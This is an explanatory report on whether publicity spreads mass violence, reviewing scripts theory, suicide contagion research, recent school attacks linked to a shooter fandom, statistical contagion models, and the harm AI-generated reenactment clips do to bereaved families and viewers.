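### Scripts

The criminologist Ray Surette argues that media stories shape crimes more than they cause them. People who already want to commit a crime take from these stories a technique, a target or a time, but seldom a motive. *When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) builds on this idea. A script is a stored sense of how an event goes, including the situation, the steps and what follows. It comes to mind more easily if the person encountered it recently, often, vividly or in a state of strong emotion. The person then judges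 it against their own beliefs and goals, and almost everyone rejects a script for murder.

Surette's evidence gives little reason to expect many copycat massacres. In his research, a minority of prisoners said they had attempted a crime they had seen depicted, usually borrowing a technique. He concludes that copying is more common in theft and other crimes with a practical aim than in violence that expresses a feeling.

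Mohiyeddini designed the model for mothers with psychosis who kill their children, and nobody has tested it. He expects its stages to apply to mass shootings, but not its definition of vulnerability, since a grievance is not a clinical condition. One of his examples shows how readily people take resemblance as evidence of copying. At a Texas murder trial in 2002, prosecutors suggested that a mother had taken the idea of drowning her children from a television drama episode their expert had described, but no such episode existed. An appeal court reversed the conviction, and a second jury found her not guilty by reason of insanity.

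The theories overlap, and all of them could be true of the same person, but they lead to different expectations:

| Theory | What publicity gives the person | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Evidence that violence pays | More copying of attackers who seem to gain from their acts | Attackers who gain nothing attract as many imitators |
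| Fame-seeking | A reason to attack, or to kill more | Attackers choose targets and methods that will draw attention | They make the same choices when they expect no publicity |
| Scripts | A form for violence the person already wants | Methods, dress or timing follow the story, even if the number of attacks stays the same | Attackers resemble the publicised case no more than other cases |

### The evidence from suicide

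Suicide is the best-established case of people imitating what they learn from the media. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled 14 studies of suicide rates after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. Suicides in the general population rose by 13% (likely range 8% to 18%), typically over about four weeks. In 11 studies of reports that gave the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%.

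The rise in total deaths suggests that publicity did more than change the choice of method, and that some people died who would otherwise have lived at least a little longer. The studies followed people for two months at most, so they can't show how many of those deaths would have happened later anyway.

The effect of suicide coverage depends on whom the story is about. Suicides rose by 17% in studies of coverage of entertainers and by 8% in studies of other celebrities. In *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, Ha and Yang (2021) found that suicides in South Korea rose by 16.4% within a day of reports of a celebrity suicide, and that people reacted more strongly to celebrities of their own gender. For suicide coverage in general, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found almost no change in suicides with each additional article.

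Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 108 papers, of which 69 found that media stories increased suicides and 16 found no effect. In that research, suicides by entertainers and politicians prompted imitation, while those of famous villains did not. These findings suggest that people imitate someone they admire or identify with, which makes them harder to apply to killers. Most people regard a mass killer as a villain, but his fans don't, so the suicide research would predict a risk mainly among them.

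The 13% figure is also uncertain. Results varied widely between studies, and small studies that found no effect seemed to be missing, perhaps because nobody published them. The estimate fell to 10% when the researchers kept only one of three studies about the same actor. Domaradzki left out research on the internet and social media, so his review cannot show whether the pattern holds on TikTok.

Suicides and attacks may be connected, since nearly half of active shooters in the United States kill themselves or refuse to surrender and are killed by police, according to Lankford and Madfis. But an effect of publicity is much harder to detect in attacks than in suicides. Researchers could detect a 13% rise from 1,000 suicides a month to 1,130, but not from two attacks a month to 2.26. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues looked for an effect in the dates of many attacks in *Contagion in Mass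 Killings and School Shootings* (2015), while other researchers have studied individual attackers.

### From Madison to Antioch and Evergreen

On 16 December 2024, a 15-year-old girl killed a student and a teacher at a school in Madison, Wisconsin, injured six other people and killed herself. In CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, Smith and two colleagues traced her influence on later attackers. A document attributed to her profiles earlier attackers in Finland, Crimea and Turkey whom she seems to have idolised. It suggests that her interest in mass violence began as early as 2020, when she was about 11.

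Five weeks later, a 17-year-old killed one student and wounded another at Antioch High School in Nashville. He had praised the Madison attacker in his journals and was delighted that one of her accounts had followed his. The two had been in contact before either attacked. When she posted a last photograph from her school's bathroom, an account connected to him replied and urged her to livestream.

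In September 2025, a 16-year-old injured two students at Evergreen High School in Colorado and then killed himself. He left no manifesto. He had tried on TikTok to recreate a photograph that the Madison attacker posted before she died, and had worn a shirt that recalled one of the Columbine attackers.

This evidence doesn't show that the Antioch attacker influenced the Evergreen attacker. Both looked back to the Madison attacker, and the Evergreen attacker also looked back to Columbine. In November 2025, bombs injured 97 students at a high school in Indonesia, and the 17-year-old suspect had posted a video that appeared to imitate the Madison attacker's bathroom photograph. Lankford and Madfis report an earlier, more direct sequence in the United States, in which the man who shot two television journalists near Roanoke, Virginia, in August 2015 cited the Charleston attacker, and the Umpqua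 attacker cited the Roanoke gunman less than two months later.

The Antioch attacker's journals are strong evidence of a copycat attack because he identified his model in them. The evidence shows that the Evergreen attacker copied the Madison attacker's image, but not that he planned his shooting around hers. It doesn't show that either boy would have refrained from attacking if he had never heard of her. The message urging her to livestream suggests that the Antioch attacker was drawn to such violence before her attack was publicized. None of this evidence concerns AI clips, so the spread of Madison's influence doesn't depend on them.

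### What synthetic clips might change

No published study appears to have tested whether AI-generated reenactments influence attackers, so the possibilities below are inferred from the three theories and the suicide research.

AI-generated clips could keep an old attack in people's minds. News coverage fades, but fans can make new videos of the 1999 Columbine attack every day, and an engagement-ranked feed may show many of them to someone who watches to the end. Script theory predicts that repetition and vividness would make the idea of an attack come to mind more easily. A 15-second clip of a killer dancing contains almost no information about how to carry out an attack, so it would probably reinforce the idea without supplying a plan. It also leaves out the killer's death or imprisonment and the grief of those left behind.

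The clips also let would-be attackers see the admiration they once had to imagine, in likes, approving comments and requests for the next video. Smith and his colleagues argue in CTC Sentinel that attackers from the fandom aim their gestures and clothing at insiders, who can recognise them. An attacker whom newspapers barely mention could therefore still expect tributes from fans, and cheap generators make these easier to produce for every attacker, however obscure.

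A death toll beside the dancer works like a score, suggesting that more deaths bring more fame. Viewers can compare attackers at a glance, which could encourage the competition between attackers that Lankford feared. This may be the format's most worrying feature, because it could affect how many people an attacker tries to kill as well as whether the attack happens.

Videos of killers putting on make-up or playing with animals could weaken the revulsion that may have kept people from imitating famous villains in the suicide research. People imitate those they identify with, and it is easier to identify with a killer shown as a shy teenager who likes cats than with one described in a police report. But people who already find the killer attractive are the most likely to watch these videos.

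Age may matter too. Smith and his colleagues recorded 21 attacks and plots linked to the fandom in 2024 and 2025. The median age of the people responsible was 17, so most were born well after Columbine. Older viewers can compare a clip with the news coverage they remember, but for a teenager it may be the first account of the attack. A first account can introduce an idea instead of strengthening one the viewer already has.

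Making clips could also reduce the risk of violence for some people. A lonely teenager who wants the fandom's approval can get it by making videos, without hurting anyone. If attention is the goal, as Meindl and colleagues suppose for fame-seekers, an easier way to get it might replace violence. But research that Mohiyeddini cites found that violent fantasy can reinforce itself because it relieves unpleasant feelings, and that offenders with more elaborate violent scripts tend to be more violent. Making clips could be an outlet for some people and a rehearsal for others, and nobody knows which is more common.

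### Do the clips attract people who are already at risk?

An attacker's interest in earlier killings may result from a disposition to violence rather than cause it. The man who attacked the school in Newtown in 2012 had spent more than two years on a forum that idolised mass killers, perhaps because he already admired them. Mohiyeddini makes this selection effect central to his model and concludes that resemblance between two attacks is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

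If teenagers who are disposed to violence are more likely to watch reenactments, viewers can be much more likely to attack than non-viewers even if the clips influence no one. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a million teenagers are disposed to violence, and that 80% of them watch reenactments, compared with 5% of the others. Suppose also that one in 100 of the disposed teenagers will attack regardless of what they watch, and that none of the others will. Eight of the ten attackers would then be viewers, and viewers would be about 75 times as likely to attack as non-viewers.

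Selection and influence can also operate together. A teenager may look for one clip, get 50 more from the feed and become more committed. Psychiatrists face the same uncertainty with individual patients. *Forensic psychiatry in the age of the internet* describes an adolescent who used online forums to plan a mass shooting, and raises the possibility that the forums also gave him the idea. In PsyPost's *New research reveals an alarming fact about copycat mass shooters*, the researcher Silva says copycats get almost all their information about the attackers they imitate from media coverage and social media. That doesn't explain why they sought out the information.

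Even if publicity influences only how and where someone attacks, it can affect how many people die. Someone who wants to hurt one classmate could copy a plan for killing 20.

### Evidence that could separate influence from selection

Mohiyeddini proposes checking whether an attacker's writing, searches and planning changed after they saw a particular story. The strongest sign would be a rare detail from the story that was absent from good earlier records, then appeared in the person's plans and later in the attack. A sharp increase in searches or rehearsal for an existing plan would also be evidence. To guard against coincidence, researchers would check whether the attack resembled that story more closely than it resembled other well-known attacks.

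Testing whether the Madison shooting influenced the Antioch attacker would mean comparing his journals and searches from before and after it happened on 16 December 2024. If his plan was already complete by then, the shooting probably changed little. If he set a date or changed his method soon afterwards, the case for influence would be stronger. That would not prove influence, because something else in his life could have changed both his interests and his plans. Few attackers leave records detailed enough for this comparison.

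Researchers also need to compare attackers with people who never attacked, because studying attackers alone can mislead. Suppose that either a strong disposition to violence or heavy exposure can lead someone to attack. Attackers with a weak disposition would then tend to have had heavy exposure, because their disposition alone would not have led them to attack. A study of attackers alone would therefore find a relationship between disposition and exposure that might not exist among everyone else.

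A platform could test influence more directly by removing these clips from the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users, a method that could also measure amplification. Deliberately showing the clips to vulnerable teenagers would be unethical. Because attacks are rare, researchers would compare more common behaviour across users, such as searching for an attacker's writings, following fan accounts or posting threats. If the group with fewer clips did less of this, prior disposition could not explain the difference.

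## Statistical tests of contagion in mass killings

To test for contagion, researchers take the dates of every mass killing in a country over several years and check whether the killings are closer together than they would be by chance. Nearly all of this research uses American data.

Mass killings can cluster by chance alone. Several of the studies use a USA Today list of 232 American killings with at least four dead between 2006 and 2013, an average of one every 12.5 days. If the dates were random, about one killing in seven would still come within two days of the previous one, and people following the news could easily mistake those pairs for copying.

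### The self-exciting model

Towers and colleagues looked for clustering beyond chance with a self-exciting model, in which each event makes another more likely for a while. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. The model predicts the number of killings on a given day as follows:

Expected killings = baseline + N × (sum of the influence of every earlier killing on that day)

Influence of one killing on the d-th day after it = e^(−(d − 1)/T) − e^(−d/T)

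The baseline is the rate of killings from all other causes. N is the average number of further killings that one killing sets off, and T is the average time, in days, that its influence lasts. The influence is strongest on the first day, shrinks by the same proportion every day after that, and adds up to 1 over all days.

Towers and colleagues calculated the baseline as a running average of the killings, so that a gradual rise in the rate would not look like contagion. They also adjusted it for regular patterns, such as the larger number of mass killings on Saturdays. They found the values of N and T that made the observed dates most probable, and checked whether the model fitted better than one without contagion.

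| Sample | Cases | Further cases per case (N) | Average duration in days (T) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mass killings, 2006–2013 | 232 | 0.28 [0.10, 0.56] | 13.3 [4.6, 58.6] | 0.004 |
| Mass killings with guns | 176 | 0.30 [0.12, 0.56] | 13.2 [4.3, 46.8] | 0.002 |
| Mass killings without guns | 56 | 0.23 [0.04, 0.64] | 11.9 [3.2, 89.5] | 0.037 |
| School shootings, 1998–2013 | 188 | 0.22 [0.10, 0.42] | 12.9 [5.4, 53.3] | under 0.001 |
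| Mass shootings with three or fewer dead | 373 | 0.28 [0.00, 0.62] | 38 [0, 90] | 0.18 |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably consistent with the data. The p-value is the probability of seeing at least this much evidence of contagion if there were no contagion. The school result is close to an independent test, because only six of the school shootings were also on the list of mass killings.

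For killings with guns, the share of the influence that falls on the first day is 1 − e^(−1/13.2), or 0.073. Multiplying that by 0.30 gives 0.022 extra killings. The overall rate was 176 killings in 2,922 days, or 0.060 a day, which is one every 16.6 days. Towers and colleagues write that mass killings with guns happen every 12.5 days, but that figure fits their full sample of 232.

The average of 0.060 mass killings with guns a day in the United States includes some caused by contagion. If each killing sets off an average of 0.30 more, the baseline without contagion is 70% of the total, or 0.042 a day. A single killing after a quiet spell would then raise the expected number for the next day from 0.042 to 0.064, and the chance of at least one that day from about one in 24 to about one in 16.

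| Days after a killing | Extra killings expected on that day | Extra killings expected up to that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 7 | 0.014 | 0.123 |
| 14 | 0.008 | 0.196 |
| 30 | 0.002 | 0.269 |

About a third of the extra killings come after day 14, although journalists often report that the effect "lasts 13 days". The killings that one killing sets off can set off others, so each killing eventually leads to an average of about 0.43 more. The estimates are imprecise. The interval for N means that contagion could account for 21 to 99 of the 176 killings, and the interval for T runs from four days to nearly seven weeks.

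Towers and colleagues suggest that shootings with few deaths may be less contagious because they are more common and less sensational. The table gives only weak support for this. The estimate for those shootings is 0.28, the same as for all mass killings, but it is less certain and is consistent with zero, so the result doesn't show that smaller shootings are less contagious.

Killings that happened close together in time were not especially close in distance. This is consistent with an influence spread by national news, but also with any other cause that affects the whole country at once. Towers and colleagues did not measure media coverage and describe their analysis as a test for contagion "by whatever means".

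### Tests against random dates

Lankford and Tomek (2018), in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, compared the dates of the same 232 killings with 500 simulated sets of random dates, 116,000 dates in all. They found no evidence of contagion within 14 days. They also found none when they compared killings that had drawn different amounts of public attention, though they left open the possibility of copying over longer periods.

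Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) replied in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* that this test could hardly have detected contagion. Their contagion model predicts more killings than would occur by chance in the first few days after a killing, and fewer from about a week onwards. These differences nearly cancel by day 14. Random dates would put 69% of killings within 14 days of the previous one, while the model predicts 71%, which was also the real figure.

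The objection is sound. Among 232 killings, two percentage points is about five cases, and random variation in the percentage is about three points either way. Reliably detecting such a small difference would require roughly 4,000 killings, which would take well over a century to occur at the American rate. Lankford and Tomek's result is therefore weak evidence against contagion.

Towers and colleagues also fitted both models to the number of days between killings and compared them using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises complexity (lower is better). The contagion model scored 260.8 and the random-dates model 272.3. They then applied both models, without refitting them, to 102 killings from 2014 to October 2017, and the contagion model again did better, by 313.3 to 324.9. This second result is the best evidence for short-term clustering, because the models were fitted before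 those killings happened. But the random-dates model assumed a constant rate, so it would fit badly if anything made killings cluster, even if the cause was not contagion.

Other researchers have found the dates consistent with chance. In *Random Acts of Violence* (2017), King and Jacobson examined 323 mass killings between January 2006 and October 2016 and found them spread evenly over time. Within categories such as family killings and public killings, they seemed to be "memoryless", meaning that the time since the last killing did not help predict the next. King told the Illinois News Bureau that people hear about these killings more and wonder whether they are becoming more frequent, although the rate had stayed steady. A steady rate over ten years is compatible with contagion that lasts two weeks, so only the memoryless result is evidence against Towers and colleagues' finding. Splitting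 323 killings into categories leaves few in each, which limits that test.

King and Jacobson returned to the question with Hornberger in *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing* (2025). According to Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, the three modelled killings as random arrivals at a constant rate, recorded at regular intervals. They found no prominent contagion among public mass killings but some evidence of a subtle effect. This differs less from the result of Towers and colleagues than it may seem, since their extra 0.022 killings a day is also subtle.

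### Does news coverage carry the effect?

If news coverage spreads mass killings, more coverage should lead to more killings. A simple comparison can't show this because shootings also cause coverage. *The Contagion of Mass Shootings* (Fox, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) therefore modelled shootings and news stories together, so that each could raise the rate of the other. The study used public mass shootings since 2000. According to The Trace, an American news outlet that covers gun violence, it counted stories in more than a dozen newspapers, on several television programmes and on the Associated Press wire.

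Fox and colleagues found that shootings greatly increased news coverage, especially in the first three days, but that coverage had little effect on the number of shootings soon afterwards. They conclude that the data rule out strong self-excitation. This is the most direct test of news coverage, though its sample is small. It covers the attacks people have most reason to imitate, because family and gang killings seldom make national news.

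Jetter and Walker (2018), in *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings*, reached the opposite conclusion. They measured the share of airtime on ABC's main evening news that went to segments with "shooting" or "shooter" in the headline on 1,205 days between January 2013 and June 2016. The average was 3.7%. They compared this share with the number of mass shootings in the following week, counting any incident in which a gunman shot at least four people.

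An ordinary regression found no relationship between ABC's coverage of shootings and later shootings. Jetter and Walker suspected that other events were hiding one, since national unrest, for example, might push shootings off the news while also causing more of them. They therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. Their instrument was the number of people killed worldwide by extreme temperatures and wildfires. When such disasters kill many people, ABC has less time for shootings, but would-be shooters have no obvious reason to change their plans. If fewer shootings follow, the reduced coverage is a plausible reason.

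With this method, each extra percentage point of airtime led to 0.83 more mass shootings over the next seven days. At average coverage, that is about three shootings a week, or 55% of all mass shootings in the period. The effect appeared four to ten days after the coverage and had faded by day 12. As a check, Jetter and Walker found no link between coverage and shootings in the week before it. Excluding disasters in the United States barely changed the estimate. The Trace reports that the final version, published in 2022, found an effect lasting up to a month.

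The method is clever, but the effect is too large to take at face value. The list of shootings includes gang violence and other incidents that national television mostly ignores, and it's hard to see how the evening news could cause more than half of them. When Jetter and Walker counted deaths instead of shootings, coverage appeared to explain 96% of the deaths. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about a fifth of all shootings to more than nine-tenths. Leaving out 2016, when election news filled the programme, lowered the estimate from 55% to 32%.

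The instrument also depends heavily on a few very deadly days. Without the worst 1% of disaster days, its statistical strength fell below the usual threshold, though the estimate stayed high. Weather might also affect shootings directly. A cold spell that kills people in Europe could coincide with one that keeps Americans indoors. Jetter and Walker adjusted for the month, which accounts for ordinary winter cold but not an unusually cold week.

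If the effect is real, the delay of four to ten days leaves little time to plan, which suggests that coverage mostly prompts people who already have a gun and some intention to use it. The working paper measures the amount of coverage but not its content, so it can't distinguish imitation from a wish for fame.

In *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings*, Lin, Fei and colleagues (2018) used Google to count the web pages about mass shootings that appeared between each public mass shooting and the next from January 2005 to May 2018. They then divided each count by the number of days between the two shootings. The more pages there were per day, the shorter the gap before the next shooting, with a strong correlation of −0.70. The relationship remained after they adjusted for the growth in both shootings and online articles over time.

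Their measure could produce this result without any contagion. Suppose every shooting leads to 1,000 articles in its first week and none after that. If the next shooting comes 10 days later, the average is 100 articles a day, and if it comes 100 days later, the average is 10. Coverage per day would then depend entirely on the gap, even though every shooting received the same attention. News coverage does peak early and fade, so some of the correlation must arise this way. Lin and colleagues say they can't tell whether coverage caused the shootings, and that they did not measure social media.

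### Tweets about school shootings

*Social media appears to affect the timing, location, and severity* (Garcia-Bernardo, Qi and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to testing the role of social media. The study matched the dates of attacks on American schools and colleges with 72 million tweets containing the word "shooting", of which 1.1 million also contained "school". When tweets about school shootings rose from 10 to 50 per million, the chance of another attack within a week doubled. Tweets that contained only "shooting", or both "mass" and "murder", showed no pronounced relationship with attacks.

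Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues call this a statistical association that hints at causality. Deadly attacks produce more tweets, but also more television coverage, talk at school and fear, and any of these could be the cause instead. The school calendar might also create part of the association, because in July there are few attacks on schools and presumably few tweets about them. The tweets were also text, and most people who tweet about a school shooting are probably passing on news or expressing horror, so the tweets are a poor stand-in for a video of a dancing attacker.

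They also fitted a self-exciting model and found that an attack raised the rate of further attacks by three to ten times, especially in the ten days afterwards. For school shootings, the estimates by Towers and colleagues imply a rise of only about two-thirds on the first day. The studies that find contagion therefore differ widely on its size.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as a mass shooting. *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) applied one method to four lists of shootings. Its self-exciting model estimated how influence fades from the dates of the shootings, without assuming a particular pattern.

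| List | Period | Cases | Further shootings per shooting | Share of those within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign | 2005–2013 | 477 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Stanford | 1999–2016 | 262 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Gun Violence Archive | 2012–2020 | 2,669 | 0.66 | 90% |
| Mother Jones | 1999–2020 | 92 | 0.46 | 2% |

The Gun Violence Archive lists every incident in which at least four people are shot, about 300 a year. The magazine Mother Jones uses stricter criteria and lists about three a year. Nearly all the apparent contagion in the Archive's list happens within two weeks, but almost none of it does in the Mother Jones list. Whether a study finds short-term contagion can therefore depend on which list it uses.

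The results depend just as much on the baseline, which Boyd and Molyneux assumed stayed the same throughout each period, even though 40% of the shootings on the Mother Jones list happened in its last five years. A model with a fixed baseline attributes such a rise to contagion, even if something else caused it. Boyd and Molyneux acknowledge that a changing baseline might fit better. The implausibly high figure of 0.90 for the Brady list may have a similar explanation.

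Even a changing baseline misses short-term swings. Fox told The Trace that outside forces such as economic conditions could influence shootings, and that school shootings happen only in term time. Suppose mass killings never influence one another, but the rate is 0.08 a day in bad months and 0.04 in good ones. The average is 0.060, as in the data for killings with guns. Because a killing is more likely to happen in a bad month, the day after a killing is also more likely to fall in one, and the expected number on that day is about 0.067. This twofold swing would produce about a third of the first-day boost that Towers and colleagues estimated, and a fivefold swing would produce all of it.

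The rate of shootings in general could plausibly vary twofold over the year, since Jetter and Walker's data show more than one a day in summer and fewer than one every two days in January. But Towers and colleagues found no seasonal pattern in the 232 mass killings, so other causes of clustering probably explain only part of their result.

Public attacks are rare, which limits every study of them. The list that Diouane and Silver used has 123 public mass shootings from 2000 to September 2024. If the dates were random, about 22 shootings would fall within 13 days after another one, give or take five. If each shooting set off 0.30 more on average, that would add more than 20 to the count, which a good test would detect. An average of 0.05 would add only about four, too few to distinguish from chance. This is why Fox and colleagues can rule out strong contagion in public shootings but not a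 weak effect.

The tests also look for effects within days or weeks, while copying can take years. Diouane and Silver describe research by Lankford and Silva, who found that nearly 80% of copycat mass shooters attacked more than a year after their role model, with an average gap of about eight years. A test with a two-week window misses nearly all of these copycats. So the studies that find no contagion don't contradict the evidence that attackers copy one another, and the studies that do find it are mostly not detecting attackers who write about Columbine in their journals.

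The self-exciting models can't easily separate such slow influence from the general trend. Suppose Columbine had inspired one additional attack every year since 1999. The model that Towers and colleagues used would count those attacks as baseline, because its running average would be slightly higher every year. A model with a fixed baseline would count them as contagion, but it would do the same with a rise caused by easier access to guns or any other lasting change.

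Diouane and Silver instead divided attacks from 1966 to 2024 into 128 in which the gunman died at the scene and 72 in which he survived. They estimated that each attack with a surviving gunman set off 0.34 further attacks in which the gunman died (95% interval 0.09 to 0.81), over about 20 days. The estimated influence in the other direction was close to zero. They suggest that survivors stay in the news longer because of investigations and trials, and that imitators want the notoriety without the punishment.

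This interpretation goes beyond the evidence. Diouane and Silver did not measure news coverage, and for attacks since 2000 alone, the estimated influence fell to 0.25 and its duration to about four days. Their method also restricted every estimate to between 0 and 1, so no interval could cross zero, and one that starts just above zero is weak evidence of influence. The interval for the strongest estimate starts at 0.09, which makes that result harder to dismiss, but it depends on what followed only 72 attacks.

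### Media that no study has tested

These researchers measured television, newspapers, a news wire, web pages, Google searches and tweets. None measured video on social media, fan edits or synthetic reenactments. Most of their data also end before TikTok became a major source of such videos. Jetter and Walker's news records stop in 2016 and Lin and colleagues' in 2018. Diouane and Silver's data run to 2024 but include no measure of media.

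The results on news coverage also don't automatically apply to reenactments. A self-exciting model is designed to detect influence that rises and falls within days, as news coverage does, whereas fans can keep reenacting an old attack for years. If reenactments influence anyone, they probably do so through the slow copying that these models miss. A finding for or against short-term contagion would therefore be only weak evidence about whether the clips are dangerous.

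To adapt Jetter and Walker's method, a researcher would need a daily count of views of AI reenactments and an event that changed that count for reasons unrelated to violence, such as a technical fault that took a platform offline in one country but not in its neighbours. The closure of Sora may not qualify, because comparable generators were already available and the supply of clips may hardly have changed. Attacks are so rare that the researcher would have to study threats instead.

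ISD's count of attacks linked to the fandom can't be used to test for contagion, because it leaves out attacks with no such link. If people who would have attacked anyway became interested in the fandom first, linked attacks would rise while the total stayed the same. A test would need the dates of every comparable attack in the same countries, linked or not, going back several years.

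## Harm to bereaved families and to viewers

Much of the harm from synthetic reenactments occurs whether or not they make attacks more likely, which is still an open question. Families are harmed when a clip reaches someone who loved the person in it, and viewers are harmed when they come across a distressing clip while scrolling. The evidence on families comes from a few people who chose to speak publicly. Nobody seems to have surveyed bereaved relatives about these clips, so the number who have seen one is unknown.

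### Murdered children who tell their own stories

Most of the popular clips in which murder victims narrate their deaths featured children, according to the games site Kotaku. In 2023 it found one with more than two million views, in which an AI-generated boy describes how his father tortured and killed him. The website All That's Interesting, summarising a Rolling Stone report, describes another about a toddler whose grandmother killed her in 2018. The maker changed the girl's first name but kept her middle name, surname and manner of death, so her mother would have recognised the story.

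In 1993, two 10-year-old boys abducted two-year-old James Bulger from a shopping centre on Merseyside, England, and murdered him. OODA Loop's *AI is being used to give dead missing kids a voice* (2023) describes a clip in which a childlike voice says that he could have lived if his mother had turned right instead of left. His mother, Denise Fergus, had expressed that regret herself, and the clip turns it into something close to an accusation from her son.

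LBC's *'Disgusting'* reports that Fergus told the radio station she had no problem with people telling the story, since everyone already knows it, but objected to the use of a dead child's face. By 2025 she was campaigning for a new law. She said of the videos, "It's something that you can't get away from," and that the people posting them "don't understand how much they're hurting people". BBC's *James Bulger's mum seeks AI law to curb clips of murder victims* is consistent with her second remark. It found that several accounts used one format for murder victims from around the world, apparently for clicks and money.

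Other makers set out to be cruel. In *‘Digital desecrations’* (Mantzarlis, 2026), a journalist counted more than 20 AI videos of Renée Good within a week after an American immigration officer killed her in Minneapolis in January 2026. In one, she jokes about having a splitting headache. He sent TikTok 102 videos of her and other people who had died tragically. The company deleted 41 and labelled some of the rest as AI. YouTube, which bans realistic simulations of dead people describing their deaths, decided that none of the three videos he sent broke its rules.

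Parents of children killed in school shootings also have to live with the killers' fans. Max Schachter, whose son was killed in the Parkland shooting, wrote about these fans for Safe Schools for Alex. He reports that investigators found a wall of photographs of mass shooters, including the Parkland attacker, in the bedroom of a 14-year-old who attacked a Georgia high school in 2024. He describes the fandom as built "out of the worst day of my life", and he refuses to print any attacker's name.

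### What the clips take from the dead and their families

Most obviously, the maker of a reenactment takes a person's face and voice. People have long exploited images of the dead. Mantzarlis quotes the scholar Tonia Sutherland on the lynching postcards that white Americans once mailed to relatives. But the researcher Julie Carpenter told him that AI generators go further than pictures, because they show the dead saying and doing new things with the authority of their own likeness.

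Some makers say they avoid real photographs out of respect for the family. This protects the victim's likeness, but it does not protect the family's privacy or ease their grief. A mother can stop reading a news report about her child's murder, but a feed may show her an AI version of the child without warning. Strangers also send clips to relatives. After OpenAI launched its Sora app in autumn 2025, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams had to ask people to stop sending her AI videos of her father (Axios, *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage*, 2025).

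Clips can also distort the record of what happened. Kotaku notes that the 2023 videos often gave the wrong age, race or name for the victim. LBC's Flaminia Luck describes a TikTok account that posted an invented emergency call from a 20-month-old girl who had died alone after six days without care. A viewer might remember the call as evidence. The mother of Jay Slater, a young man whose disappearance had set off conspiracy theories, told LBC that some content creators refused to accept the facts established at his inquest. She and his friends also came across doctored photographs with his face on tortured bodies.

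The maker of a reenactment could get every fact right, give the victim an invented face, and still wrong the family by turning the death into entertainment. Correcting factual errors would therefore help only some relatives.

### Why the law gives the dead little protection

American libel law covers living people, as the journalist Niamh Rowe points out in an article about Sora. A defamation claim belongs to the person whose reputation was harmed, so relatives usually can't sue over an insult to someone who has died. They have no claim of their own unless the clip portrays them falsely. An accurate account of a murder would not be libel even if the victim were alive.

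Similarly, privacy claims generally end at death because the law treats a privacy violation as an injury to the person's own feelings. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Deepfakes of the deceased* explains that dead people typically have no legal rights in Britain, although copyright may help if someone made the deepfake from a protected photograph or recording. This remedy is narrow because a newspaper or school photographer may own the best-known picture of a victim, and a maker who generates a new face may have copied nothing the family owns.

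Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the use of their name, voice and likeness, mostly in commerce. The law treats this right as a kind of property, so heirs can inherit it in some states. The right suits film stars, whose likenesses earn money, much better than a murdered toddler. The law article *A Right to Be Left Dead* criticises the New York and Louisiana statutes for applying the same tests to the living and the dead, arguing that death changes the reasons for restricting an AI likeness. P'ng (2024), in *The Resurrection Will Not Be Televised*, proposes a federal right that would cover injury to a dead person's dignity as well as loss of property.

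The outcome of a lawsuit against the company behind the generator is also uncertain. Section 230, a federal law, shields American platforms from liability for what their users post, but the courts have not settled whether it also covers a company whose own model produced the video.

The British government told the BBC in 2025 that such videos are illegal under the Online Safety Act where an offence is committed, and that platforms should remove them quickly. A government source added that people who post them could be prosecuted under rules on obscene or gross material. But the regulator, Ofcom, can act only against companies that neglect their duties and cannot order them to remove a particular clip.

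Fergus considers this inadequate. Jemimah Steinfeld of Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, replied that the videos already appear to be illegal and that a new law might catch legitimate ones. She has a point, since the existing rules covered the clips but were not being enforced. Fergus said that TikTok had not answered her requests to remove videos of her son, yet TikTok, YouTube and Instagram all took clips down after the BBC contacted them. A new law would help if it gave relatives a right to an answer to such requests, a narrower measure than a ban on AI content.

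Services that recreate the dead rarely explain how an outsider can object. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, examined the public pages of 93 systems, including memorial chatbots, pet memorials and voice-cloning tools. For 82 of the systems, they found little information on how an affected person could object or seek redress. They looked only at public, mainly English-language pages, so some companies may have procedures they don't advertise, but a relative without an account would have no way to find them.

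### Distress after watching real attacks

Viewers who didn't know the victims can be hurt as well. The best evidence comes from surveys about news coverage of real attacks. *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2014) surveyed 4,675 American adults two to four weeks after the 2013 bombings. It measured how many hours a day they had spent on coverage, including social media, in the week after the attack, and scored their symptoms of acute stress, such as intrusive memories. The average score was about 43.

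| Exposure | Difference in stress score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.9 hours of coverage a day | +2.6 |
| 3 to 5.9 hours a day | +6.4 |
| 6 hours a day or more | +15.9 |
| Direct exposure to the bombings | +6.2 |

In the first three rows, the comparison group is people who followed the coverage for less than an hour and a half a day. The figures are adjusted for earlier mental health problems, income, education and exposure to previous disasters. People who followed the coverage for six or more hours a day also had about nine times the odds of a high stress score, though only 4.5% of the whole sample had one.

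Journalists overstated the result when they reported that the news was more stressful than being there. Holman and colleagues counted people as directly exposed if someone close to them had been at the site. Of the roughly 450 people who met that definition, only about 53 had been at or near the bombings themselves. The study also can't show that coverage caused the stress. The Conversation's *Media more stressful for some than witnessing Boston bombs* explains that people who were already distressed may have watched more to cope.

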